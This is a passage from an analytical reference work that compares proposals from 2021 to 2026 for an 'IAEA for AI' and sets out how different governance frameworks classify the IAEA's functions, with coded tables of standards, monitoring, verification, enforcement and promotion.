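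Listing such an agency under both distribution and enforcement would be more accurate, but it would still leave out how the two functions are connected. Suppose one agency trains doctors to use AI in any country that asks and separately inspects data centers under a treaty. Another offers the training only to countries that admit its inspectors. Both agencies would appear in the same two categories, but only the second could withdraw training from a country that kept inspectors out of a data center.

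## What the proposals specify, 2021 to 2026

Two agencies can do the same kinds of work but connect them differently. Most people who have called for an "IAEA for AI" did not even list the work the agency would do. A few wrote long designs, but others wrote only a paragraph or made a remark to reporters, so readers had to guess the rest.

### Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency

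*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposed an agency modeled on the IAEA two years before politicians took up the idea. The agency would borrow the IAEA's bargain between states, its limited mandate, and the way member states run the organization.

The mandate centers on a few "red lines" that every state would have to enforce. States would ban lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, and AI that people might be unable to control or contain. They would also prevent the use of any system that nobody could trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would write safety standards, share information about "rogue" systems of unknown origin, and receive reports of emergencies that might cross borders. The reporting role follows the notification convention that governments adopted after Chernobyl. Chesterman doubts that a state would report an emergency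 if it thought nobody could identify it as the source.

Chesterman's design is based on the IAEA but includes no laboratory inspections. Chesterman also rejects a register of AI systems as unworkable because it might have to include every computer program. Investigators would instead start from a harmful system and try to find out who made it, which Chesterman concedes might be impossible. Even if they succeeded, it would usually be after the harm, whereas nuclear inspectors try to notice missing material before anyone can turn it into a bomb.

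Chesterman compares "AI for Good", the slogan of a series of UN conferences, with Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", and suggests that a bargain could serve both the leading AI powers and everyone else. But the article doesn't specify what technology, money or training the agency would provide.

The abstract makes the agency's enforcement role sound stronger than the rest of the article does. In the abstract, the agency exists partly to "enforce global 'red lines'". Chesterman later points out that the IAEA has no enforcement powers of its own and leaves most of the pressure to states, with the Security Council as a possible last resort in an emergency. Someone who read only the abstract could reasonably classify the agency as an enforcement body.

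Chesterman discusses who would run the agency, which the 2023 calls mostly did not. Chesterman thinks the IAEA has been more effective because its small Board, rather than the conference of all members, oversees its work. The proposed AI agency would add ways for industry, academics and activists to take part.

### The calls of 2023

In April 2023, Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called for an International Agency for AI in *The Economist*. They cited the IAEA, including its inspection rights, as one precedent and the aviation body ICAO as a softer alternative, but did not choose between them. Their own agency would be a neutral non-profit that brought governments, companies and others together to look for technical and political solutions. Its aim, to promote "safe, secure and peaceful" AI, adapts the IAEA's motto. Peter Kirchschläger used nearly the same words for the International Data-Based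 Systems Agency proposed in Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight*. That agency would also help decide which AI products could go on sale, a power the IAEA has never had over reactors.

The best-known proposal is a paragraph of about 140 words in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". An international authority would oversee any project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system and how they secured it. This list of powers ends in "etc.", and the three men described their ideas as "initial thinking". They did not set the threshold or say who would write the standards.

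Parts of OpenAI's proposal go well beyond what the IAEA does. IAEA safeguards apply through agreements with states, while OpenAI describes an authority over "any effort" above the threshold, which would include companies. The IAEA can report what it finds at a power station, but a national regulator decides whether the station may run. OpenAI's leaders also suggested that the new organization could back an agreed limit on how fast AI capabilities grew each year, whereas the IAEA has no similar role in limiting the pace of nuclear engineering.

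The proposed agency would have much stronger powers over developers than the IAEA has, but it would omit much of what the IAEA does. It would concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Unlike the IAEA, it would have no role in handling emergencies, promoting the technology or sharing it with poorer countries.

At the end of May 2023, the Elders proposed the safety agency that Maas and Villalobos classed under enforcement, and also called for sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries. Their most specific request was for one or more countries to go through the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, draft a treaty creating the agency. This in effect left the agency's powers to the drafters.

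António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, added his support on 12 June. OODA Loop summarized his remarks to reporters as support for a proposal by "some artificial intelligence executives" for a watchdog like the IAEA. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also places his support soon after OpenAI's post. But supporting a body like the IAEA did not commit Guterres to OpenAI's list of powers. He praised the IAEA as a knowledge-based institution with some limited regulatory functions. That description of the agency is fair, but a body that fits it would be much weaker than an authority that can stop a company from deploying its product.

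Five weeks later, Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity inspired by models such as the IAEA, ICAO or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. These three bodies do very different work, but he was clearer about the new entity's purpose. It would help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and run monitoring and governance arrangements agreed by governments.

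### Whether the callers kept to the idea

Altman, who had earlier proposed an IAEA-like body, wrote in *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that it was only one possible model. One alternative was to link national AI safety institutes and give countries that accepted "democratic" AI rules access to a fund for computing capacity. Another was ICANN, which manages internet domain names. Chesterman had rejected ICANN as a model in 2021, arguing that regulating AI requires more than technical coordination. In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Altman again suggested that the world might need something like the IAEA, this time to coordinate AI policy and respond quickly to change.

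In September 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for a slowdown similar to the limit on capability growth in OpenAI's 2023 post. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes their call without mentioning an international agency to back it. The 2023 plan included both the limit and an inspectorate, but people can ask for either without the other.

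Guterres also moved away from the IAEA name. At the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, he called for a "sustained and structured conversation" and for oversight based on the UN Charter's principles, according to UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). By then he had appointed the advisers who later decided against recommending an agency. In September 2025, he cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as precedents for regulating AI (UN News, 2025). These fields of cooperation span many treaties and organizations, so they are a less specific model for a new body than the IAEA is.

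### The calls of 2026

Publications in the autumn of 2026 again cited nuclear history, but mostly left out the IAEA. In September, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world had already governed. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, chaired the Elders when they proposed their IAEA-like agency. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. The methods for governing the two risks are very different, since the World Health Organization mostly depends on governments to report outbreaks and has no equivalent of nuclear inspectors.

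The same week, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated to succeed Guterres, told the news agency AFP that the world should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. In Lrytas' account of the interview, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she said that the United States and China had to reach an agreement and that regulation should start immediately, but she did not name the IAEA or any other agency.

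A-Baki's emphasis on Washington and Beijing is closer to the treaties by which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals than to the IAEA, which does not regulate the nuclear powers' arsenals. "Like nuclear weapons" therefore doesn't mean the same as "like the IAEA", though a headline writer could still easily present the interview as a call for an "IAEA for AI".

Guterres made a more detailed call on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked governments to agree within a year on a "multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight". He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, The Express Tribune reported. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that they could learn from one another,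 according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He does not mention the IAEA in either report.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states needed common baselines for frontier AI and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". He named nuclear energy, along with aviation and medicine, as a technology that people trust because governments held its makers to account. In Xinhua's report of the speech, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), "verify" refers to finding out how dangerous a system is, not whether a state is keeping a promise, and "safeguards" refers to protective measures in general. Those two words, together with "nuclear", could still suggest an IAEA.

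Readers are most likely to disagree about the phrase "independent oversight." It could mean an international inspectorate, a panel of scientists who review companies' tests, or a rule that every country must have a regulator free of industry control. The request for "basic requirements" fits the last reading quite well, because a framework can require national oversight without creating an international overseer.

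Separate initiatives now also cover some of the work that others have assigned to an "IAEA for AI". The UN has set up a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At the dialogue's first meeting in July 2026, Guterres announced a fund for AI and a network for building countries' AI capacity (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Guterres may have left promotion out of his request for oversight because he was already pursuing it separately.

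### The proposals compared function by function

The table rates eight proposals on seven functions. The ratings are this reference's own, and they follow these rules:

- "Stated" means that the author describes the new body, or someone working with it, as doing this kind of work.
- "Implied" means that the work follows from something else the author says, or that the author uses the word without describing the work.
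- "Not addressed" means neither.
- Naming the IAEA does not count as implying its functions. Otherwise the name alone would fill every gap.
- Verification implies monitoring, because nobody can judge compliance without information. Monitoring does not imply verification.

| Proposal | Standards | Implementation help | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement | Promotion | Emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
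| Chesterman, 2021 | Stated | Not addressed | Stated | Implied | Stated | Implied | Stated |
| Marcus and Reuel, April 2023 | Implied | Implied | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Implied | Not addressed |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Implied | Not addressed | Stated | Stated | Implied | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| The Elders, May 2023 | Implied | Not addressed | Implied | Implied | Not addressed | Stated | Not addressed |
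| Guterres, June and July 2023 | Implied | Implied | Stated | Not addressed | Not addressed | Stated | Not addressed |
| Belfield, 2024 | Stated | Implied | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Not addressed |
| A-Baki, September 2026 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Guterres, November 2026 | Stated | Not addressed | Implied | Implied | Implied | Not addressed | Implied |

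Enforcement was the hardest column to code. Chesterman and Belfield are rated "stated" because they explain who would apply pressure, although in both cases that is mainly governments, not the agency. The authority OpenAI proposed could restrict deployment, but is rated "implied" because OpenAI's leaders described the restrictions as something any advanced project might face, not as a penalty for breaking a rule. Guterres's 2026 remarks mention holding companies to account, which suggests consequences of some kind, but he did not describe them.

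Of the 56 cells, 24 are "not addressed", 17 are "implied" and 15 are "stated". Seven of the "not addressed" cells are in A-Baki's row, which is arguably unfair to include because A-Baki asked for regulation, not an agency. Without that row, 17 of 49 cells, or about a third, are "not addressed".

The two long academic designs, by Chesterman and Belfield, state 9 of their 14 cells and leave 2 unaddressed. The six short political or public statements state 6 of 42 and leave 22 unaddressed. Without A-Baki, the short statements leave 15 of 35 unaddressed, still three times the rate for the academic designs. Two designs are too few to prove much about academic work in general. Maas and Villalobos reviewed many more proposals and found most of them vague, including academic ones.

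Longer proposals aren't always clearer. OpenAI's paragraph says that the authority would inspect systems and test for compliance, while Chesterman's 30-page paper leaves readers to infer verification. OpenAI's paragraph is clearer on this point because it concentrates on inspection and covers almost nothing else.

Every proposal except A-Baki's at least implies common standards. No proposal explicitly has the agency help governments put those standards into practice, even though the IAEA does a lot of advisory work of this kind. Six of the eight leave out emergencies, although a duty to report accidents would be one of the easier parts of the IAEA's work to copy.

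The fourth coding rule matters more than any single rating. Six of the eight proposals name the IAEA, if Marcus and Reuel's brief mention counts. A reader who assumed that every proposal naming the agency wanted all its functions could change as many as 15 of the 24 empty cells to "implied". The other nine are in the proposals by A-Baki and by Guterres in 2026, which don't name it.

Other people might rate some cells differently. For example, Guterres's "monitoring and governance" arrangements of 2023 arguably imply verification, and the promotion Marcus and Reuel had in mind may be little more than a motto. Whether a function is "stated" or only "implied" doesn't affect the number of empty cells. The seven columns also leave out questions that would matter in a negotiation, such as whether the body would deal with states or companies, which AI systems it would cover, and who could outvote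 whom.

### Why speakers leave functions open

A proposal for an international agency can be vague without being careless. The agency gets its powers from a treaty, which governments negotiate after someone has persuaded them to start. The IAEA began with Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, which proposed an agency that would collect and store nuclear material from the governments that had it, and find ways to use it for peaceful purposes such as medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower left the size of the contributions, the procedures and other details to private talks, and negotiators took almost three years to agree on the Statute.

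Eisenhower's 1953 speech was only a partial guide to what the IAEA would become. The agency still promotes peaceful uses, but it never became the central store of material he described. Someone who coded the speech at the time would have marked promotion as "stated", but might not have guessed that inspections, most of which came later with the NPT, would become the agency's best-known work. Detailed proposals for AI may be no better a guide to which functions will matter most.

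The Elders openly left the details for later when they asked for specialists to draft a treaty. Guterres had an additional reason to leave out details. As he said in June 2023, only member states could create an agency, so a detailed plan from his office might have looked like an attempt to decide the matter for them. It would also have preempted the advisers he was about to appoint.

Leaving functions unspecified also keeps more governments involved. Chesterman observes that "stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members", and calls this weakness of international law a feature. In Bridgetown, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also reported that participants wanted an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Governments can support both aims at a summit, but they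 might find it harder to agree on an inspectorate that could tell a country to stop testing a model.

There may also be no single agency to describe. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicts that several institutions with different functions will develop alongside one another. If so, a politician who promised one body with all seven functions would be more specific but also more likely to be wrong.

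A company may also have less creditable reasons for supporting an international body. The body may never exist, so supporting it requires almost nothing of the company, and it can sound responsible while putting off rules that would bind the company sooner. OpenAI partly answered this suspicion by suggesting that companies could voluntarily begin doing what such an agency might one day require, and that individual countries could follow. Outsiders can then check, without waiting for a treaty, whether the company lets them inspect its systems and accepts limits on deployment when a test goes badly. But a company's good conduct would not settle what powers the agency should have.

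Vagueness becomes harder to excuse over time. In June 2023, it was reasonable to endorse an agency in a sentence and leave the rest to experts. By November 2026, Guterres's own advisers had reported, and researchers had published detailed plans for inspecting data centers and tracking chips. His later call is in some ways more specific than his earlier ones, because it includes common baselines, a testing regime and openness about incidents. It is less specific about the institution, because he doesn't say whether the "independent oversight" would come from a new agency, an existing one or national regulators.

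Guterres may again have had little choice. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he was asking governments to begin discussions and that he leaves office at the end of December. He gave them a year, almost all of which will fall in the term of a successor they had not yet chosen when he spoke.

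## Why the frameworks give different labels

The frameworks also give different labels to the real IAEA, which has a published statute and almost seventy years of records. Vague proposals therefore cannot be the only reason the labels differ.

### The four labels side by side

| Label | Where it comes from | What an agency does to earn it | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance organization | Ho and colleagues | Sets standards and helps governments apply them | Whether it has inspectors |
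| Enforcement body | *International AI Institutions* | Helps prevent the spread or misuse of something dangerous | Who imposes penalties, if anyone does |
| Monitoring and verification regime | *Governing dual-use technologies* and Belfield | Checks whether states keep their commitments | Who writes the rules, and whether members get anything in return |
| Agency for promotion and safeguards | Stafford and Trager, O'Keefe and others | Offers technology in return for limits and checks | How strict the checks are |

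Only "governance organization" and "enforcement body" come from frameworks with a fixed list of categories. The other two labels come from writers who were mainly interested in one aspect of the IAEA. So some of the disagreement is between people who were not choosing from the same list.

The labels are also compatible. One agency could write safety standards, inspect data centers to stop dangerous projects, report its findings, and share AI with states that admitted its inspectors. All four labels would apply to that agency, and they conflict only if a reader takes one of them as a complete description.

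### Comparing the IAEA with simpler institutions

Two more frameworks provide a check. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick assign four functions to the AI institutions they foresee: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and promoting collective security. Microsoft's 2024 volume on older institutions also lists four: managing major risks, setting standards, building scientific consensus and widening access to resources.

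| Institution | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | Klein and Patrick | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate science) | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | Scientific understanding | Scientific consensus |
| ICAO (aviation rules) | Governance Organization | Policy coordination | Standards | Standards |
| CERN (physics research) | AI Safety Project | Joint research | Scientific understanding and benefit sharing | Access to resources |
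| IAEA | Governance Organization, with the fuel bank under the Frontier AI Collaborative | Policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response and distribution of benefits | Benefit sharing and collective security | Risk management, standards and access to resources |

The frameworks agree about the IPCC and, apart from the wording, about ICAO. They disagree about CERN, even though it has one main job, because two of them have no category for joint research. The IAEA is the only one of the four institutions that appears in several categories in every framework.

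### Four choices that change the label

The frameworks have different starting points. Ho and colleagues, like Klein and Patrick, start from work that AI might require, while Maas and Villalobos start from published proposals. Microsoft started from existing institutions. It invited experts on the IAEA, ICAO and other bodies to a workshop in October 2023, then drew up its functions partly from what those bodies do. Its categories were therefore likely to suit the IAEA, which appears in three of the four. Microsoft writes that the agency "epitomizes" the approach of giving one institution several functions.

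A framework's designers also choose whether its categories exclude one another. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of institutions that share AI resources, recommends categories that are "mutually exclusive enough to classify". But it also lets an institution fill a whole region of its grid of five kinds of resource by eight governance functions. These rules are consistent because kinds of work can be distinct even when one institution does several of them. For example, promotion is different from enforcement, but the IAEA does some of both.

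Frameworks also differ in how finely they divide functions. Ho and colleagues have eight functions but only four institutions, and Microsoft puts standards and the consequences for breaking them in a single category. A finer division does not always settle where something belongs. For example, since 2020 the IAEA's COMPASS program has helped states carry out their safeguards duties. Klein and Patrick mention it under benefit sharing, but it could equally count as help with implementation in the Ho framework, or as part of safeguards, and therefore of enforcement, in the Maas and Villalobos review.

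The frameworks differ most in how they classify monitoring. Ho and colleagues treat it as an optional part of governance, while Maas and Villalobos list it as a means of enforcement. Klein and Patrick put checks on ordinary AI standards under standard setting, but discuss IAEA-style inspections under collective security. They classify monitoring by the danger inspectors are looking for rather than by what the inspectors do.

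Microsoft has a separate category for monitoring, but uses the word broadly. The category includes IAEA safeguards, where inspectors check compliance with a specific promise. It also includes the Financial Stability Board, which looks for threats to the world's banks and markets and can warn of a danger even when nobody has broken a promise. The volume also describes the IAEA's power differently depending on the function. States follow its safety standards mainly because others expect them to and their reputation would suffer otherwise, while a breach of safeguards can lead to Security Council action.

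Agreement between frameworks is weak evidence if one copied another. Nabil (2023) sent the UN's technology envoy *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, which includes a table of four possible AI institutions. The table puts the IAEA under the Governance Organization, but Nabil credits the table to Ho and colleagues, so it does not independently support their label.

Nabil criticizes the four models for ignoring differences between policy areas such as arms control, human rights and trade. Sorting by policy area wouldn't give the IAEA a single label either, because its safeguards would belong with arms control and much of its technical cooperation with international development.

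### Recent frameworks that do not sort by function

Several frameworks from 2025 and 2026 sort institutions in other ways. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) sorts them by structure. It describes the calls by OpenAI's leaders and António Guterres for a body like the IAEA as a "centralized approach", and prefers a looser network of institutions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sorts by legal force and puts the NPT and the IAEA under "hard law", along with the chemical weapons treaty and its inspectorate.

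*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates IAEA safeguards on six aspects of good governance. It gives them a strong rating for dividing authority between levels of government, because the agency verifies and reports while states regulate their own nuclear industries. The authority OpenAI proposed would probably rate lower, since it could itself restrict deployment.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) groups proposals by the technology they need. It puts Belfield's agency and the four Ho institutions together because it argues that they all depend on technical tools that are not yet good enough, such as reliable metering on chips. That argument is fair for an inspectorate but not for the Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess scientific evidence and could start work without chip metering.

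Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen AI institutions and agreements to see where a new organization proposed by China would fit. They looked at who may join, how complete the organization is, and what it emphasizes. An institution earns points on their five-point completeness scale for having a charter, permanent staff, its own budget, voting rules and a clear membership. They did not include the IAEA, but under their rules it would score 5, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal would score 0.

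The index of emphasis would not show the IAEA's dual mandate. It adds an institution's scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts its scores for rights and safety. An agency that gave full weight to development and safety, and none to the rest, would score 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an agency that gave no weight to any of the five. The index is meant for comparing institutions that favor one group of goals over the other, and it suits that purpose.

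Existing AI institutions are hard to tell apart by function, which is one reason to look beyond it. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes a variety of new and partly overlapping arrangements. According to Guey and colleagues, Geith and others coded more than a hundred institutions in an earlier study and found only weak differences between their functions.

By contrast, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) describes the IAEA by function, as a body that combines inspections with technical assistance. This description is close to the "promotion and safeguards" label, but the paper presents both functions as parts of nuclear safety, which the agency handles separately from safeguards.

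### OpenAI's proposal under each framework

OpenAI's 2023 proposal is a good test because it is short and focuses mostly on oversight of the most advanced AI projects. Suppose it also said, "The authority will also help poorer countries gain access to AI." The table shows how the labels would change. Maas and Villalobos, Klein and Patrick, and Brookings classified the original proposal, and Ho and colleagues cited it in a footnote on the Governance Organization. The other entries follow from each source's definitions.

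| Framework or reading | Original proposal | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Governance Organization | Adds the Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Nabil | Governance Organization | Adds the Collaborative, if judged by its work |
| Maas and Villalobos | Enforcement | Probably adds distribution of benefits |
| Monitoring and verification | Fits, except for the power to restrict deployment | No change |
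| Promotion and safeguards | Does not fit | Fits in part |
| Klein and Patrick | Collective security | Adds benefit sharing |
| Microsoft | Risk management and standards | Adds access to resources |
| Brookings | Centralized | No change |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Hard law, if a treaty creates it | No change |
| Guey and colleagues (index of emphasis) | About −1 | About −0.5 |

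The sentence adds a category in every framework that sorts by function, and it doesn't remove any. The entry for Maas and Villalobos is marked "probably" because they have no rule for second listings, although a brief remark was enough for the Elders to get one.

The new version fits "promotion and safeguards" only in part because it doesn't make access conditional on inspection.

The label in Nabil's entry depends on how a reader uses the table. The table lists the IAEA only under the Governance Organization, so a reader who matched proposals to precedents would leave the label unchanged. A reader who went by the descriptions would add the Collaborative, which promotes access to AI.

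Three frameworks classify the same paragraph of the original proposal differently, as governance, enforcement and collective security. All three classifications are based on the same powers of inspection and restriction, and none depends on a guess about a promotional role, so the different labels come from the frameworks.

### How much the proposals overlap

If "IAEA for AI" described one kind of agency, proposals that use the name should include similar functions. One way to check is to compare the functions that the coded table marks as "stated" or "implied" for two proposals. Their overlap is the number of functions they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It ranges from zero, when they share no functions, to 100 percent, when all their functions match.

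| Proposals | Shared functions | Functions in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Guterres, 2026 | 4 | 5 | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |
| Chesterman and Belfield | 5 | 7 | 5 ÷ 7 = 71% |
| OpenAI and the Elders | 3 | 5 | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
| OpenAI and Guterres, 2023 | 2 | 6 | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% |
| Guterres, 2023 and Guterres, 2026 | 2 | 7 | 2 ÷ 7 = 29% |
| OpenAI and Marcus and Reuel | 1 | 6 | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% |

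Klein and Patrick write that Guterres "quickly endorsed" OpenAI's idea in 2023, but his proposal that year and OpenAI's share only standards and monitoring. OpenAI's proposal is much closer to Guterres's reported remarks in 2026, in which he did not name the IAEA.

A-Baki's call specifies no functions, so its overlap with every other proposal is zero. The other seven proposals form 21 pairs, with an average overlap of 54 percent. Six of those seven name the IAEA, and their average overlap with one another is also 54 percent. Their average overlap with Guterres's 2026 call, which doesn't name the IAEA, is 52 percent. In this small sample, two proposals overlap in their functions by about the same amount whether both name the IAEA or only one does.

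*International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos, does better at grouping similar proposals together. It puts the proposals by Chesterman, OpenAI and the Elders under enforcement, and these three have an average overlap of 64 percent. It puts Marcus and Reuel's agency under political consensus-building, and that agency's average overlap with the other three is only 28 percent. "Enforcement" may still be a poor word for what the three agencies would do.

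The percentages depend on how the functions are coded. If only "stated" functions count, the overlap between Chesterman and Belfield falls to 50 percent (3 ÷ 6). The overlap between OpenAI and the Elders falls to zero, because OpenAI explicitly describes monitoring and verification while the Elders explicitly describe only promotion. The measure also weights every function equally, although a government would probably care more about inspectors than about help with implementation.

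### Three explanations and how to test them

The labels might differ because the IAEA has several functions and rightly belongs in several categories, because each framework draws its boundaries differently, or because the proposals are so vague that people have to guess how to classify them. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

The frameworks label Chesterman's agency differently even though its design is detailed, so vagueness does not explain the disagreement. Maas and Villalobos put it under enforcement. Under the Ho definitions, it would be a Governance Organization, because it would write standards and might check compliance. Klein and Patrick's scheme would divide it between standards and collective security, which covers autonomous weapons, uncontrollable AI and early warning. Vagueness affects only one possible label, benefit sharing, because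 Chesterman does not specify the benefits.

The frameworks also label Belfield's agency differently. It would be both a Governance Organization and a Collaborative under the Ho framework, since it would set standards and promote access to AI. It would fit the policy coordination, enforcement and distribution models in Maas and Villalobos. Klein and Patrick's scheme would put the agency's standards and compliance checks under standard setting, where they discuss ICAO, rather than under collective security, where they discuss an "IAEA-Type Organization". This fits Belfield's own view that the existing proposal closest to the agency is modeled partly on ICAO.

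Frameworks can therefore label a proposal differently even when it is clear. In shorter proposals, vagueness can also cause disagreement within a single framework. For example, Guterres's 2026 request would probably fit either policy coordination or enforcement in the Maas and Villalobos review, depending on what he meant by "independent oversight".

Looking at one function of the IAEA at a time helps separate the other two explanations. If the labels differ only because the agency has several functions, the frameworks should give the same label to any one function.

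The frameworks agree about promotion. Ho and colleagues, Maas and Villalobos, and Klein and Patrick all cite the fuel bank as a precedent for sharing access or benefits, and Microsoft puts the agency's technical assistance in its access category. But they disagree about safeguards. Ho and colleagues put inspection under governance, Maas and Villalobos under enforcement, Klein and Patrick under collective security, and Microsoft under risk management.

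Some people describe an "IAEA for AI" as a promoter and others as an inspectorate because the IAEA has several functions. Even people who are all thinking of the inspectors may call it a governance organization, an enforcement body or a monitoring regime, because category boundaries differ between frameworks.

### Whether the disagreement does any harm

There is a good case that the difference in labels doesn't matter, because the frameworks have different purposes and most of them explain their categories. Ho and colleagues wanted to help people design institutions, while Maas and Villalobos wanted to organize a large literature. Hatz also notes that several proposals deliberately combine features of the IAEA, ICAO, the IPCC and CERN, and a single label would be of little use to the people proposing them.

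Dividing the IAEA between categories can even improve the argument, because it let Klein and Patrick reject one part of the nuclear model and adapt another. They doubt that an IAEA-like organization could handle AI's security risks, because AI spreads more easily than nuclear technology and private companies dominate its development. But they expect a moderate version of the NPT's conditional access to be useful for sharing AI's benefits.

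Nabil's essay, which later appeared in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, is an example of how a label can mislead. Its original table credits Ho and colleagues as the source but omits the fuel bank, which they had listed as a precedent for the Collaborative. A reader of the table would see the IAEA only as a model for standards and compliance. Nabil then argues that an organization like the IAEA, "designed to monitor the compliance of foreign governments and nuclear plants", would be much less appropriate for AI.

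Nabil also says that helping developing countries build AI capabilities is an increasingly crucial problem and that the UN could advise them. The IAEA does similar work in nuclear medicine and farming, but Nabil does not consider this work as a model. Including the fuel bank might not have changed Nabil's conclusion that the UN should work through its existing bodies, but it would have made clear that the objection applies to inspections and not to everything the IAEA does.

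Gomes's paper lost information in a similar way by repeating the "enforcement" label without the agency's other categories. In both cases the original framework was more precise than the later summary. The risk of being misled is therefore greatest for people who see a label secondhand, probably including most officials who read a short briefing on an "IAEA for AI". An official who expects an enforcement body may refuse to discuss a plan that involved only reports and inspections.

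## How supporters and critics use the IAEA's name

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" in a sentence or two say little about what the agency would do. They can still make a point about how dangerous AI is or what governments can do, and some critics object to those points more than to any particular agency.

### What the name adds to a proposal

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI described the IAEA as an example of the world putting guardrails on a "very dangerous technology", according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. An interviewer later asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the work on the atomic bomb. Hassabis replied by calling for an international institution to govern AI, citing the IAEA as an example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the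 Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Because the question was about guilt and catastrophe, the IAEA's name was a fitting answer whether or not he had inspectors in mind.

The name can also make a new agency seem possible. According to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the successful creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology. RSIS reports that 81 nations approved the agency's statute in October 1956. This was a tense phase of the Cold War, so the example suggests that rivals can agree on an institution while they still distrust each other. But the agency's powers grew slowly, so while its founding is good evidence that rivals can create a modest agency, it is poor evidence that they would create one able to stop a company from training a model.

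A familiar name may also attract supporters who want different things. Belfield lists academics, companies, states, the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres among those who proposed an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023. OpenAI's version had little in common with Guterres's. Finding out whether the name won anyone over would require comparing reactions to the same proposal with and without it.

These examples show how people use the name, but not why they chose it. Altman has used it to make points about danger and feasibility and, by 2026, to ask for faster coordination. He may have been adapting to his audience, or his views may have changed. Some people suspect that AI companies like the comparison because it makes their products sound powerful. That suspicion is reasonable, but sincere alarm would explain their public remarks at least as well. Internal drafts or lobbying records would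 be much better evidence of their motives.

### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

Researchers can find the nuclear analogy useful without wanting to copy the IAEA, according to Hatz's 2025 review. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace", then followed up their reference lists. To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and arguments for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons. That left 43 works, which Hatz sorted into four problem areas:

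- the early development of a transformative technology, with studies of the years around the first atomic bomb
- international security and strategy, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, where most discussion of the IAEA belongs
- domestic safety regulation, with lessons from nuclear power regulators and liability law

Much of the nuclear analogy has nothing to do with the IAEA. Hatz's central finding is that the analogy serves several purposes that don't require AI to be much like nuclear technology. One is to give researchers concepts for describing rivalry. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from seeking AI dominance because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure.

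Nuclear history also provides warnings. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security, and Ord concludes that AI developers can't count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety research. The differences between the two technologies can be as informative as the similarities, because they can reveal that a method that worked for uranium will fail for software.

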